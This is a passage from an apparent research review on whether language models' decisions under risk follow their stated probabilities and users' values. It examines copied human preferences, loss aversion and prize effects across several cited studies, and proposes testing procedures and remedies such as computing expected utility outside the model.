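All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's decision together. Adding the decision reduced the error by an average of 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, compared with 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout.

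The results fit monotonicity better. Nine of the 16 pairings met the strict version of the condition, which requires every change in choices between neighbouring groups to go in the expected direction. Another six were consistent with a weaker version, and only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated it. Higher reported probabilities usually went with more decisions suited to a sick patient.

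These conditions can't replace a prize swap. Suppose that offering a watch as the prize adds ten points to every probability a model reports, but the model still chooses according to its original beliefs. Each inflated number would still correspond to exactly one belief, so the reports would satisfy both conditions. The researchers would detect the inflation only by comparing these reports with those for an egg.

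Yamin and colleagues also discuss prize independence by name, but their check changed the scoring rule, not the prize. They told the models that their probabilities would be scored using a standard measure of squared error. GPT-5's and DeepSeek-R1's answers changed about as much as they did between repetitions of the original question, while Llama's changed considerably more.

### One belief behind many decisions

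If a model has a stable belief about an event, a single number should predict its answers to many questions about that event. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this with 16 prompts for each of 500 cases in three domains. The models judged whether patients should be tested for kidney disease, which player in the deception game Werewolf was the werewolf, and how social science experiments would turn out. Three of the prompts asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision.

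For each case, Smolin and Wilder estimated a hidden belief *z* between 0 and 1 from some of the model's answers and used it to predict the others. For decisions with two options, their formula was

ln(P(acts) / (1 − P(acts))) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z* / (1 − *z*))

where *a* and *b* are numbers fitted for each prompt, and *b* must be positive so that a stronger belief makes the action more likely. For highly capable models, this one number explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in held-out answers. Adding a second hidden number brought no detectable improvement. With the best models, a single reported probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of the belief estimated from all the other answers. This is good evidence that asking a capable model for a probability measures something that also matters for its decisions.

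The experiment also varied the payoffs. In some prompts, the model could bet on an event to gain *r* points or lose one. The bet breaks even when

*r* × *p* − (1 − *p*) = 0, so *p* = 1 / (*r* + 1)

With payoffs of 2, 4, 9 and 19 points, a model that maximises expected points should bet when its probability is above 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5% respectively. Other prompts described equivalent decisions by stating the threshold directly or by stating how bad one kind of error was relative to the other.

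Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. They may have been cautious, or the bet may have lowered their estimate of the event's probability, and the choices alone can't distinguish the two. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models. For these, Smolin and Wilder could also predict decisions under one description from a formula fitted to the other two, with the same *a* and *b* for every payoff. That would have been difficult if larger payoffs had strongly distorted the models' probabilities. But points in an imaginary bet carry few of the associations of a watch or an egg, so a model could pass this test even if goods would distort its probabilities.

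Smolin and Wilder also found a source of noise that researchers must allow for when they swap prizes. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from differences in the reasoning before them. A researcher who compared one answer about a watch with one about an egg could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the prize.

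### When choices change but stated beliefs do not

A model's probability estimate can also stay the same while something irrelevant changes its choice. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) had eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, choose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that paid either $10 or −$10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one had a 25% chance. The models weren't told which kind they had, but could infer it from the payoffs over six rounds.

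If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its chance of paying $10 is 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and its expected payoff is 10*p* − 5 dollars. The stock is better than the bond only when *p* is above 0.8. Starting from even odds, one $10 payoff raises *p* to 0.75, which is still too low, and a second in a row raises it to 0.9.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and had it describe the memories the picture brought to mind. The pictures ranged from a murder scene to a successful marriage proposal, and Zheng told the model that they had nothing to do with the investment. Zheng ranked the pictures in ten groups from unpleasant to pleasant. Each step up the ranking raised the share of stock choices by 1.68 percentage points. Zheng calculates an effect of 16.8 points over ten steps, but the bottom and top groups are only nine steps apart, so the difference between them is closer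 to 15 points.

Each step changed the stated probabilities by only about 0.03 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and on average they stayed close to the correct values. At the same stated probability, models were more likely to choose the stock after a pleasant picture than after an unpleasant one. A researcher who saw only the choices might have concluded that pleasant pictures made the models more optimistic about the stock.

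The models' choices also departed from the 0.8 threshold when there were no pictures, so the pictures were only part of the problem. The newer GPT-5 models had a smaller gap between belief and choice, and the pictures affected them less.

In the main experiment, the models reported their probabilities after making their choice and seeing the payoff, so the picture was further back in the conversation. When Zheng asked for the probability immediately after the picture, pleasant pictures raised it slightly. The pictures may therefore have seemed not to affect stated beliefs partly because the question came late. A prize swap should mention the watch or the egg in the same message as the probability question, and as close to that question as it is to the betting question. Otherwise, the prize may appear to affect only choices because it was mentioned closer to the betting question.

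## Testing whether values copied from people override the odds

Even with the correct odds, a model can choose badly in a gamble because it gives too much weight to what people like. To test for this, a researcher can tell the model what people prefer and then set up the gamble so that following that preference leads to a worse result. Yechiam and Tarabeih did this with their two invented currencies, which the models could not have learned about in training.

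### Two currencies of equal worth

The researchers told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B, both released in 2024, that Tenits and Tanas were currencies of the same country and exchanged one for one. In half of the runs, they added that people had preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, 26 to 28, 109 to 111 and 407 to 413. In the other half, they swapped the currencies' names. Each model completed 200 runs in separate sessions.

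The model then gave its own preference between a lottery and a sure sum. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. The sure sum was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency or the other, so each run had six choices. At a one-for-one exchange rate, the lottery is always worth 10, so taking a sure 10 loses nothing, taking a sure 8 loses a fifth of the value, and taking a sure 5 loses half.

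When the sure sum was 10, 37.5% of runs followed people's preference, taking the sum in the favoured currency but not in the other. This fell to 17.0% when the sum was 5. The comparison between currencies matters because a risk-averse model might take a sure sum in either one, and Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve models they tested were risk averse.

A model that adopted people's taste would sometimes be right to take the sure sum. Suppose it values one unit of the favoured currency as much as *r* units of the other. The lottery is then worth

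0.5 × 10*r* + 0.5 × 10 = 5*r* + 5

and a sure sum of *S* in the favoured currency is worth *S* × *r*. The sure sum is better under these conditions:

| Sure sum in the favoured currency | Value given up at the official rate | The sure sum is better if *r* is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | More than 1 |
| 8 | 20% | More than 1.67 |
| 5 | 50% | No value is high enough |

The reported choices show only that people valued the favoured currency at more than 12/11, or about 1.09, times the other. That justifies taking a sure 10 but gives no reason to take a sure 8. A sure 5 is worse on average at any exchange rate, because the lottery offers an average of 5 favoured units plus 5 units of the other currency. Taking it would make sense only for a very risk-averse model that valued the other currency at almost nothing, and the prompt had said that the currencies were equal. The 17.0% is therefore better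 evidence of a fault than the 37.5%, which could come from models that used people's taste as a harmless way to break a tie.

However, the experiment did not vary the odds. Both outcomes of the lottery were worth 10 units, so a model could find the right answer without considering probability. The results show that a copied preference can override expected value, but testing whether it can override long odds requires a different gamble.

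### Choices that imply no preference

In their second study, Yechiam and Tarabeih reversed the amounts. People now preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, 111 to 109 and 413 to 407. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make the same choices, because the Tenit amount was always larger. The choices show that people valued a Tana at no more than about 1.015 Tenits, but they aren't evidence that people preferred Tenits.

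The models again favoured the currency that people had chosen, but less so when this meant giving up more. In all its written answers, GPT-4o inferred that people preferred that currency. For example, it took the choice of 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas as a sign that people liked Tenits. Whether the models copied people more or less than in the first study is unclear, because the paper gives an effect size of 0.72 for the second study but both 0.61 and 0.82 for the first.

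Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models copied behaviour without working out what it meant. This is plausible, but the prompt encouraged the mistake. It still said "people tend to treat them differently" before giving the examples, and in every example people chose the same currency. A reader might reasonably assume the writer meant to describe a preference, even though the numbers didn't show one. Removing that sentence would make the test fairer.

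The favoured currency also came first in every reported choice and in the description of the lottery. Swapping the names between runs ruled out a preference for the word "Tenits", but not a tendency to favour whichever currency the prompt mentioned first. Runs without any information about people would have helped to measure this tendency, but neither study included them.

### Copying an aversion to losses

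The next experiments tested whether models would copy an attitude to risk. Yechiam and Tarabeih described six coin flips, each with a $6 gain on tails and a loss of between $2 and $7 on heads. They told the models how people in a fictional experiment had responded, then asked whether the models would accept each flip.

A loss-aversion coefficient summarises the answers, with 1 meaning that losses and gains count equally. If a model accepts a $4 loss but refuses a $5 loss, for instance, its coefficient is the average of 6/4 and 6/5, or 1.35.

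| People in the fictional experiment | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided losses (10,583 people) | 1.26 | 1.74 |
| Avoided losses (43 people) | 1.22 | 1.74 |
| Sought gains (10,583 people) | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| Sought gains (43 people) | 1.07 | 0.93 |

Both models moved towards the behaviour described to them. This time, copying did not decline steadily as it cost more. The description of people affected GPT-4o more when the possible loss was $5 than when it was $6, although refusing the $5 flip gives up 50 cents on average and refusing the $6 flip gives up nothing. Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that GPT-4o was already slightly averse to losses, which would make the $5 flip the closer decision for it.

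They also see it as a sign of shallow copying that sample size had no effect, since a result from 43 people is less reliable than one from over 10,000. But 43 people were enough to show a clear difference. About 40% of the loss-averse group accepted the $5 flip, compared with 80% of the gain-seeking group. With 43 people, each figure has a standard error of six to eight percentage points, so chance would rarely produce such a large difference. A model could therefore treat the small experiment as good evidence about people without making a statistical mistake. A harder test would use a small sample with a result close to 50%.

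### The effect of reading one abstract

In the fourth study, the models read the abstract of one of three real reviews of research on loss aversion. The reviews put people's average coefficient at 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and Yechiam co-wrote the last one. GPT-4o's coefficient was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after it read the abstract reporting 1.96, and 1.04 after it read the one reporting 1.07.

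A model that accepts a $5 loss and refuses a $6 loss gets a coefficient of roughly 1.09. At 1.79, it typically accepts a $3 loss and refuses a $4 loss. After reading that people give losses too much weight, GPT-4o therefore turned down flips worth 50 cents or a dollar on average. When it read the full paper instead of the abstract, its coefficient was 1.52. Qwen's coefficient rose to only 1.17 after it read the abstract, although it had copied the fictional experiment more strongly than GPT-4o had.

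A simpler explanation than a copied bias is that the models were following instructions. The prompt told them to answer using "only" the information provided, so a model that had just read that people count losses almost double may reasonably have answered as those people would. The runs without an abstract did not include this instruction, so the rise from 1.09 to 1.79 combines the effect of the text with that of the instruction. Comparing the three abstracts with each other avoids this problem, because the instruction was present each time, but the differences between them could still come from the models following it.

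Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest that papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling prophecies by making models more biased. Their experiment supports this for a paper placed in a prompt, but it does not show that the same paper would have a noticeable effect as one of many documents in a model's training text.

The researchers also tried to reduce the copying by having GPT-4o answer all six coin flips at once instead of one after another. The description of people's behaviour then made a clear difference only when the win and the loss were equal, where either answer has the same expected value. This suggests that GPT-4o could keep the copied attitude from lowering its expected winnings when it saw the flips together. The paper calls this test a rerun of its second study, but the lotteries it describes are the coin flips from the third.

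### When other people's preferences are good evidence

Following other people's preferences is often sensible. If most guests prefer one of two hotel rooms at the same price, a traveller who has seen neither should probably take the preferred one. A currency that people favour may be easier to spend, even if the official exchange rate is one for one. Yechiam and Tarabeih accept that a model might treat a popular preference as a sign of some unknown advantage of this kind, so they ran the second study.

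The decline from 37.5% to 17.0% partly fits this explanation. A model that treated popularity as weak evidence of value would follow it when doing so didn't lower the expected payoff, and ignore it when doing so lowered the payoff a lot. But such a model would never take a sure 5, so this explanation doesn't account for the runs in which a model did.

The currency experiment also can't show whether a preference learned in training would affect choices more or less than the one it tested. The models read about that preference in the prompt just before choosing, and may have assumed they were meant to use it. A preference that comes from training, such as one for watches over eggs, could have a weaker effect because nothing draws attention to it, or a stronger one because it appears in so much text.

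### Favourites from an earlier comparison

Models can also favour an option because it won an earlier comparison, even when they are told nothing about people. *Relative Value Biases in Large Language Models* (Hayes, Yax and Palminteri, 2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 70B the payouts of eight slot machines over 20 rounds. The machines always appeared in the same four pairs, with average payouts of $15 and $18; $21 and $24; $27 and $30; and $33 and $36. The models then chose between machines from different pairs, aiming to win as much as possible.

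The most informative choices set the better machine of a poor pair against the worse machine of a richer pair. The $18 machine, for example, had nearly always beaten its partner, while the $21 machine had nearly always lost to its own. The $21 machine is still the right choice. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the machine with the higher average payout:

| Difference in average payout | Plain record of payouts | Record stating which machine paid more, and by how much | Plain record, after estimating each payout |
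|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 13–17% | 3% | 80–100% |
| $9 | 57–80% | 14–31% | 93–97% |
| $15 | 90% | 63% | 100% |

With the plain record, Llama 2 was close to chance on the $3 differences and showed no significant bias overall. But when the record spelled out the comparisons, it chose the $33 machine over the $18 one in only six of 30 runs. Both models could have averaged the past payouts, which were all in the prompt. The bias almost disappeared when they had to estimate the payouts first.

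Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2025) tested four models on five such tasks in a larger study, *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models*. They found the bias in four tasks when the prompt spelled out the comparisons, and in two when it did not. They also tested Gemma 7B, a model trained only to predict text. It chose the relatively better machine 61% of the time with the plain record and 91% with the comparisons, while a perfect player would have chosen it 62.5% of the time. The bias therefore does not require training on people's ratings of answers.

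People and some animals show the same bias, and the models may have picked it up from human writing. But Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out that it could also come from the models' architecture or inner workings. Their results matter for the currency test because they show that a model can carry a preference from one comparison into another where it no longer makes sense, even if no person ever held that preference.

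### Do feelings about prizes affect choices?

Human writing also contains many descriptions of how it feels to win and lose. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Joseph Marks and Marius Vollberg studied how models rate those feelings and whether the ratings affect their choices. They tested nine chat models in June 2026, with 30 simulated participants per model. Each participant rated 20 gains and 20 losses between £0.20 and £12, and made 90 choices between a 50/50 gamble and a sure outcome. Unlike Zheng's experiment with pictures, this one did not try to influence the models' mood.

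Eight of the nine models rated gains as more intense than losses of the same size, whereas people doing the same task had rated them about equally. An older model trained only to predict text also rated gains as more intense. Marks and Vollberg suggest that this could be because positive emotion words are more common than negative ones in human language. If so, the models learned an inaccurate picture of how much gains and losses matter to people.

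The distortion had little effect on their choices, which mostly followed expected value. The table shows how often each model took the gamble:

| Model | Gamble worth more than the sure outcome | Gamble worth less | Equal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 99.9% | 0.2% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 2.6% | 27.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97.2% | 8.6% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.9% | 5.6% | 26.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.3% | 10.0% | 38.1% |
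| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 83.5% | 10.8% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.0% | 21.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31.9% | 22.8% | 10.8% |

When the two options had the same average payoff, every model except GPT-4o mini usually took the sure one, so this preference did not lower their expected winnings. The models' loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 in studies of people. All were below the 1.79 found for GPT-4o after it read the abstract, though the two studies estimated the coefficient differently.

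For GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, the two models tested most fully, a model's own ratings predicted its choices no better than the amounts of money did. The one partial exception was Kimi K2.5 when the prompt included its earlier ratings and choices. A formula based on its ratings then did better than a single money-based formula shared by all 30 participants, but not than money-based formulas fitted to each participant separately. Kimi also chose worse in this condition, taking the gamble in only 73.9% of trials where the gamble was worth more and in 26.1% where it was worth less. The earlier answers may have misled it, or the longer prompt may have made the task harder.

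These results are good evidence that several of these models can set aside attitudes absorbed from text when the prizes are small sums of money. But nobody told the models what other people preferred, and the prices of goods were not involved. It is still unknown whether the same models would pass the currency test.

### Running the currency test on real goods

A version with goods needs two items of equal price that a user could reasonably like equally well, such as a blue mug and a green mug that each cost $12. The researcher tells the model that, in a survey, people would pay at most $13 for the blue one and $12 for the green one. The model then chooses between chances of winning each mug for a user:

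| Chance of the blue mug | Chance of the green mug | Expected values at $12 each | Blue is better if it is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | $10.80 and $10.80 | More than the green mug |
| 72% | 90% | $8.64 and $10.80 | More than 1.25 times as much |
| 45% | 90% | $5.40 and $10.80 | More than twice as much |

Across the three rows, following the survey gives up none, a fifth and half of the expected value, as in the currency experiment, but here the loss comes from worse odds. The survey also specifies how much people prefer blue, which the currency prompts did not. People value the blue mug 13/12, or about 1.08, times as much as the green one, so a model that adopted their valuations should choose blue in the first row and green in the other two.

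Choice rates alone may not show how strong the effect is. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, had models choose between matched pairs of headphones or coffee machines, with a sales claim such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" added to one product. At equal prices, the models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six cues, so these cues looked equally strong. The researchers then raised the price of the product with the cue until the models chose it half the time. The increases needed ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

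The same method works with odds. The researcher keeps the chance of getting the green mug at 90% and lowers the chance of getting the blue mug until the model's choices split evenly. If the model uses people's valuations, this should happen at about 83%, which is 90% divided by 1.08. If it happens at 60%, the model is choosing as if the blue mug were worth 1.5 times as much as the green one.

Several comparisons are needed to find the cause, each in fresh sessions:

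- **No survey.** The choices should split at 90% if the model has no colour preference of its own.
- **The opposite survey.** People would pay more for the green mug, and the odds are reversed to match.
- **An uninformative report.** People chose a blue mug for $12 over a green one for $13, which they might do just to save a dollar.
- **A neutral sentence of similar length.** This shows whether any extra sentence about a mug makes the model favour it.
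- **A user who will resell the mug.** A shop will pay the user $12 for either colour, so other people's taste no longer matters.

The last comparison addresses the objection that popularity can be evidence of value. Buecheler and colleagues make a similar point about sales claims, which can give a model useful information as well as bias it. If the split stays at 60% for a user who plans to resell, the model is following a preference that can't benefit that user. As in the value questions, each mug should come first in half of the trials.

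In separate sessions, the researcher should ask the model what each mug is worth to the user. If the model answers $13 and $12 but still takes a 45% chance of the blue mug over a 90% chance of the green one, the blue mug's popularity has overridden the odds. If it says the blue mug is worth $30, the survey has distorted its valuation, and its choice follows from that mistake.

The results will apply only to the model tested. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that shopping agents differed widely in how heavily they weighted price, ratings and reviews, and that upgrading to a newer model from the same company could change an agent's behaviour. The test is therefore worth repeating whenever the model changes.

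To test preferences learned in training, a researcher must leave out the survey and use goods whose popularity the model has already learned. For example, the gambles could offer a famous brand of batteries and a shop's own brand, with a statement that the same factory makes both to the same specification. If the model accepts worse odds to win the famous brand for a user who doesn't care about brands, it is probably relying on a preference from its training. It might also be treating the batteries as different despite the statement, so the researcher should ask it to estimate how long each pack will last.

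A more direct method is to create the preference through training. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a chosen attitude to risk, and its choices closely matched the target. A researcher could train one copy of a model on text in which people favour blue mugs and another on text in which they favour green ones, then give both copies the same gambles without a survey. Any difference between their choices would come from the training text, an effect the currency experiment could not test.

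## Correcting the choice with stated preferences, arithmetic and reasoning

The remedy has to match the fault found in the tests. Telling a model that the user prefers the egg will not correct an overestimate of the chance of winning, and telling it to calculate carefully will not help if it multiplies the right odds by values other than the user's.

| Remedy | Fault it can repair | How to check |
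|---|---|---|
| State the user's preference | The model uses someone else's valuation | Reverse the preference, then keep it and change the odds |
| Replace the goods with amounts | The model ignores a difference in value | Vary an amount around the break-even point |
| Ask for chances and values separately, and do the sum outside the model | The prize outweighs the odds or shifts the probability | Swap the prize and compare the probabilities |
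| Tell the model to maximise expected utility | The prize outweighs the odds | Include long shots worth taking and long shots worth refusing |
| Use a reasoning model | The model miscalculates or follows the wording | Change the order and the wording |

Every check of a remedy should include gambles that the model already got right. A remedy that only makes a model more cautious would stop it from buying bad lottery tickets, but would also make it refuse good bets.

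### Stating the user's preference

In 2023, ChatGPT chose correctly between the mirrored bets once the prompt stated which good the user preferred. When the odds are uneven, the prompt may also need to state how strong the preference is, and models follow this kind of information less reliably.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested whether stating preferences in the prompt corrects models' decisions on four medical diagnosis tasks. Their prompts specified how much relative weight to give to missing a disease, diagnosing a healthy patient and deferring the decision. They then inferred the weights behind each model's decisions from the probabilities it had reported and the choices it made. These inferred weights usually moved towards the specified ones, but often stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning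 came close to the target more often than the other models, but its weights still moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings, compared with 25% with minimal reasoning.

The researchers also predicted how much each instruction should improve the decisions. These predictions correlated with the actual improvement at 0.56 when they assumed the model had fully adopted the specified costs, and at 0.91 when they used the costs it had actually adopted. The improvement therefore fell short mostly because models only partly adopted the user's costs, and much less because their choices were erratic.

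Asking a model which trade-off it is using is a poor check. The trade-offs that GPT-5 reported matched 58% of its decisions with high reasoning and 24% with minimal reasoning. A better check is whether its choices change with the user's stated preferences. Suppose one user values a watch as much as two dozen eggs, and another values it as much as ten dozen. If the model must choose between a sure dozen eggs and a chance of the watch, it should switch to the watch at a 50% chance for the first user and a 10% chance for the second. If it switches at the same chance for both, it isn't using their stated preferences.

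### Replacing goods with amounts

If a model has learned that a watch costs more than an egg but doesn't use the difference when choosing, putting a number on each good may be enough to correct its choice. Models now handle sums of money well. In a second study in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, which used gambles with possible gains and losses of money, GPT-5 nano took every gamble with a positive expected value and refused the rest.

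Numbers can also have too much influence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds a dollar to the expected value:

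½ × $2 + ¼ × $4 + ⅛ × $8 + … = $1 + $1 + $1 + …

The game's expected value is infinite, though people offer only small sums to play. At the higher of two temperature settings, the median bid across the models was $10. The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses, which lowers its expected value to $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid in line with that figure. This limit makes the game worse by removing the largest prizes, yet many of the models offered more to play it. They seem to have switched to using expected value when it was finite.

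A bid of $21 is also hard to recommend to most users, because a player who paid it would lose money 15 times in 16. The user's tolerance for risk hardly matters in everyday bets on eggs and mugs, but the model also needs to take it into account when a rare, very large prize makes up most of the expected value.

The amounts should be what the goods are worth to the user. To check the remedy, a researcher can vary one amount until the model changes its choice, then compare that amount with the one at which the choice should change. The researcher can then put the names of the goods back beside the amounts. If a prize worth $20 to the user is more attractive to the model when it is labelled "watch" than when it is labelled "eggs", the model is still using its own valuation of the goods.

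### Asking separately and calculating outside the model

*DeLLMa* (2024) describes a decision procedure in which a language model lists the unknown facts that matter, forecasts how likely each possibility is, and assigns a utility to every combination of action and outcome based on the user's goal. The last step is to calculate the expected utility of each action and choose the action that scores highest. An ordinary program can do this calculation, so an attractive prize cannot reduce the weight given to the odds at this step.

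There is good evidence that separating out the probability helps. In the diagnosis experiment, Yamin and colleagues asked each model for the probability of disease in one session, then included that number in the prompt for the decision. They measured how many of the decisions a single set of costs could explain:

| Model | Patient information only | With the model's own probability added |
|---|---|---|
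| GPT-5, high reasoning | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.1% | 94.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61.3% | 85.0% |

The models' decisions became more consistent even though they received no new information about the patient, but that doesn't mean the decisions were right for the user. The researchers fitted a new set of costs to each column, and those costs changed because the models deferred less often once the prompt contained a probability. The probability was meant to clarify the odds, but it also changed the trade-off. Doing the calculation outside the model avoids this side effect.

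In two of the experiments, borrowed preferences affected the model's choices less when the procedure changed. GPT-4 Turbo mostly stopped favouring slot machines that had won earlier comparisons if it estimated each machine's payout before choosing. GPT-4o copied people's loss aversion less when Yechiam and Tarabeih had it answer all the coin flips together.

Asking for the probability before mentioning any prize also keeps the prize from distorting the estimate. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families descriptions of real cases. They asked for the probability of an event in each case, for example the probability that a student who had failed every course would drop out. In a new session, they presented the same evidence with a decision and its payoffs, and asked for the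 probability again.

When the models answered without written reasoning, their probabilities shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. The experiment comes closer to testing prize independence than most experiments on language models. But it compared questions with and without payoffs, so the shift could come from the presence of a decision rather than the size of the stakes.

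The second answer also revealed a different fault. If unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to help one who drops out costs 1,000, offering support is the better choice when the probability of dropping out is above

100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9.1%

If a model reports 30% and then withholds support, its decision is inconsistent with its reported probability. Between a quarter and a half of the models' decisions were inconsistent with the probability in the same response. Anyone using the separated procedure can check whether the probability changes after the payoffs appear and whether the choice is the best one under the reported probability.

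Neither check shows that the probability is accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) inferred each model's utility for money from the contracts it accepted and its own estimates of its chances of success. Every model's inferred utility rose with its wealth, as a rational decision-maker's should. But a model can choose sensibly by its own estimates and still lose money if those estimates are too high.

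### A shopping assistant and a mug

Suppose a shop lets a customer choose a free gift, either a plain $12 mug or a sealed box. One box in ten contains a $200 watch and the rest are empty. The customer has just broken their only mug, already owns a watch they like, and couldn't sell the one in the box. They tell their shopping assistant they would rather have the mug.

An assistant that compares expected prices will recommend the box:

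0.1 × $200 = $20, against $12 for the mug

The arithmetic is correct, but it answers the wrong question. Nine times out of ten the customer would end up with nothing, and the tenth time with a watch they don't need. The separated procedure goes as follows:

1. **List the outcomes.** The first option gives the mug for certain, and the second gives either the watch or nothing.
2. **Find the odds.** The shop states that one box in ten contains the prize. If it didn't, the assistant would estimate the chance in a fresh session that didn't mention what the prize was.
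3. **Ask the customer for values.** They would pay up to $15 for the mug, but only $10 for a watch they couldn't sell.
4. **Do the sum in ordinary code.** The mug is worth $15 to the customer, and the box is worth 0.1 × $10 = $1.

The assistant should recommend the mug. For this customer, the ranking alone would have been enough, because the good they prefer is also the more likely one. The amounts become necessary when the customer prefers the watch:

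| Customer | Value of the mug | Value of the watch | Value of the box | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a watch and cannot sell the prize | $15 | $10 | $1 | Mug |
| Would like the watch more than the mug | $15 | $100 | $10 | Mug |
| Can sell the watch for $180 | $15 | $180 | $18 | Box, if they accept the risk |

The market price does matter in the last row. Even there, the box is worth only $3 more on average and is usually empty, so a cautious customer could reasonably keep the mug.

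The third step is the weakest if the assistant fills in the values itself, as the model does in *DeLLMa*. This saves the user from answering a lot of questions when there are many outcomes, but other people's valuations can then influence the choice again. The assistant should at least show the user the values that decide the answer.

An assistant should also notice when a value is missing. Yamin and colleagues replaced one or both costs with an irrelevant sentence of similar length in half of their prompts. When the untrained models answered directly, they correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, only 11% to 43% of the time. An assistant with this weakness might recommend the box without learning what the watch was worth to the customer.

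To test the assistant, a researcher can change one fact at a time. Raising the chance of the watch to 99% should not change the assistant's answer to the first customer. Raising the watch's value to that customer to $200 should change the answer even if the chance is only 10%, because the box is then worth $20. An assistant that recommends the mug every time may just be matching the word "mug" in the request.

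### Telling the model to be rational

Telling a model to maximise expected utility is easier than adding a new procedure, but it hardly helped older models. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested twelve models from the time of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 on questions from classic psychology experiments. In one question, the model has $1,000 and can take either a sure $500 or an even chance of another $1,000. In the other, it has $2,000 and must either lose $500 or accept an even chance of losing $1,000. Both safe options leave $1,500 and both gambles leave $1,000 or $2,000, so the two answers should agree. Most people take the sure gain in the first question and gamble in the second.

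One sentence telling the models to think of themselves as rational investors using expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on questions about preferences and 3.3 points on questions about beliefs. A sentence asking them to act as ordinary retail investors lowered the share of rational answers on preference questions by 3.9 points.

Longer texts were less effective. On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step guide to calculating expected utility did not reduce the biases. Adding a summary of human biases, with a warning to avoid them, lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points. Bini and colleagues suggest that too much information hinders the models. The models may also have copied the biases described in the summary, much as GPT-4o became more loss averse after reading that people are loss averse.

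The four-step guide differs from the separated procedure, so its failure may not count against that procedure. With the guide, the models had to carry out all the steps themselves, using a utility function described only as concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds less utility. Under the paper's sample prompt, the models also had to give their choice first and then an explanation of under 50 words. If the longer prompts kept that format, the models had to choose before they could calculate.

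Telling a model to "maximise expected utility" does not specify whose utility to use. A more useful instruction would supply the user's values and ask the model to do the calculation before choosing.

### What reasoning models improve

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States, using three pairs of gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether they presented them as gains or losses, and whether they asked for an explanation. Changing the order barely affected the leading reasoning models, and the other changes affected them much less than they affected conversational models. A conversational model could recommend whichever gamble came first.

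People's choices correlated at only 0.14 with those of a player who maximises expected value, far below the leading reasoning models' choices. The human figure is probably so low because the researchers chose gambles that tend to lead people away from expected value.

Asking a conversational model to explain itself is a poor substitute for using a reasoning model. A one-sentence explanation usually brought choices closer to expected value, but a mathematical explanation often did worse. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning may produce more text without reasoning any better. The study did not separate explanations written before the choice from those written after it, although only the earlier ones can influence the choice.

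Some open models exist in both ordinary and reasoning versions, which allowed Ge and colleagues to look more closely at the cause. In choices between losses, the fitted sensitivity to differences in value was 0.01 for the ordinary Qwen2.5 7B, which makes its choices almost random, and 403 for the version with mathematical training. They found similar differences in other model families and concluded that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor.

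When models had to infer the odds from a record of 20 or 100 past payoffs, the leading reasoning models became somewhat less rational, and most of the smaller open ones became much less rational. An assistant that has sales records instead of stated odds should therefore calculate how often each outcome occurred before it compares the options.

Tak and colleagues tested models on four axioms of rational choice: transitivity, independence, completeness and continuity. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between any two options. Continuity requires that if someone ranks a watch above a mug and a mug above an egg, some lottery between the watch and the egg is as good to them as the mug. Models from several families followed the axioms more consistently when they wrote out their reasoning first.

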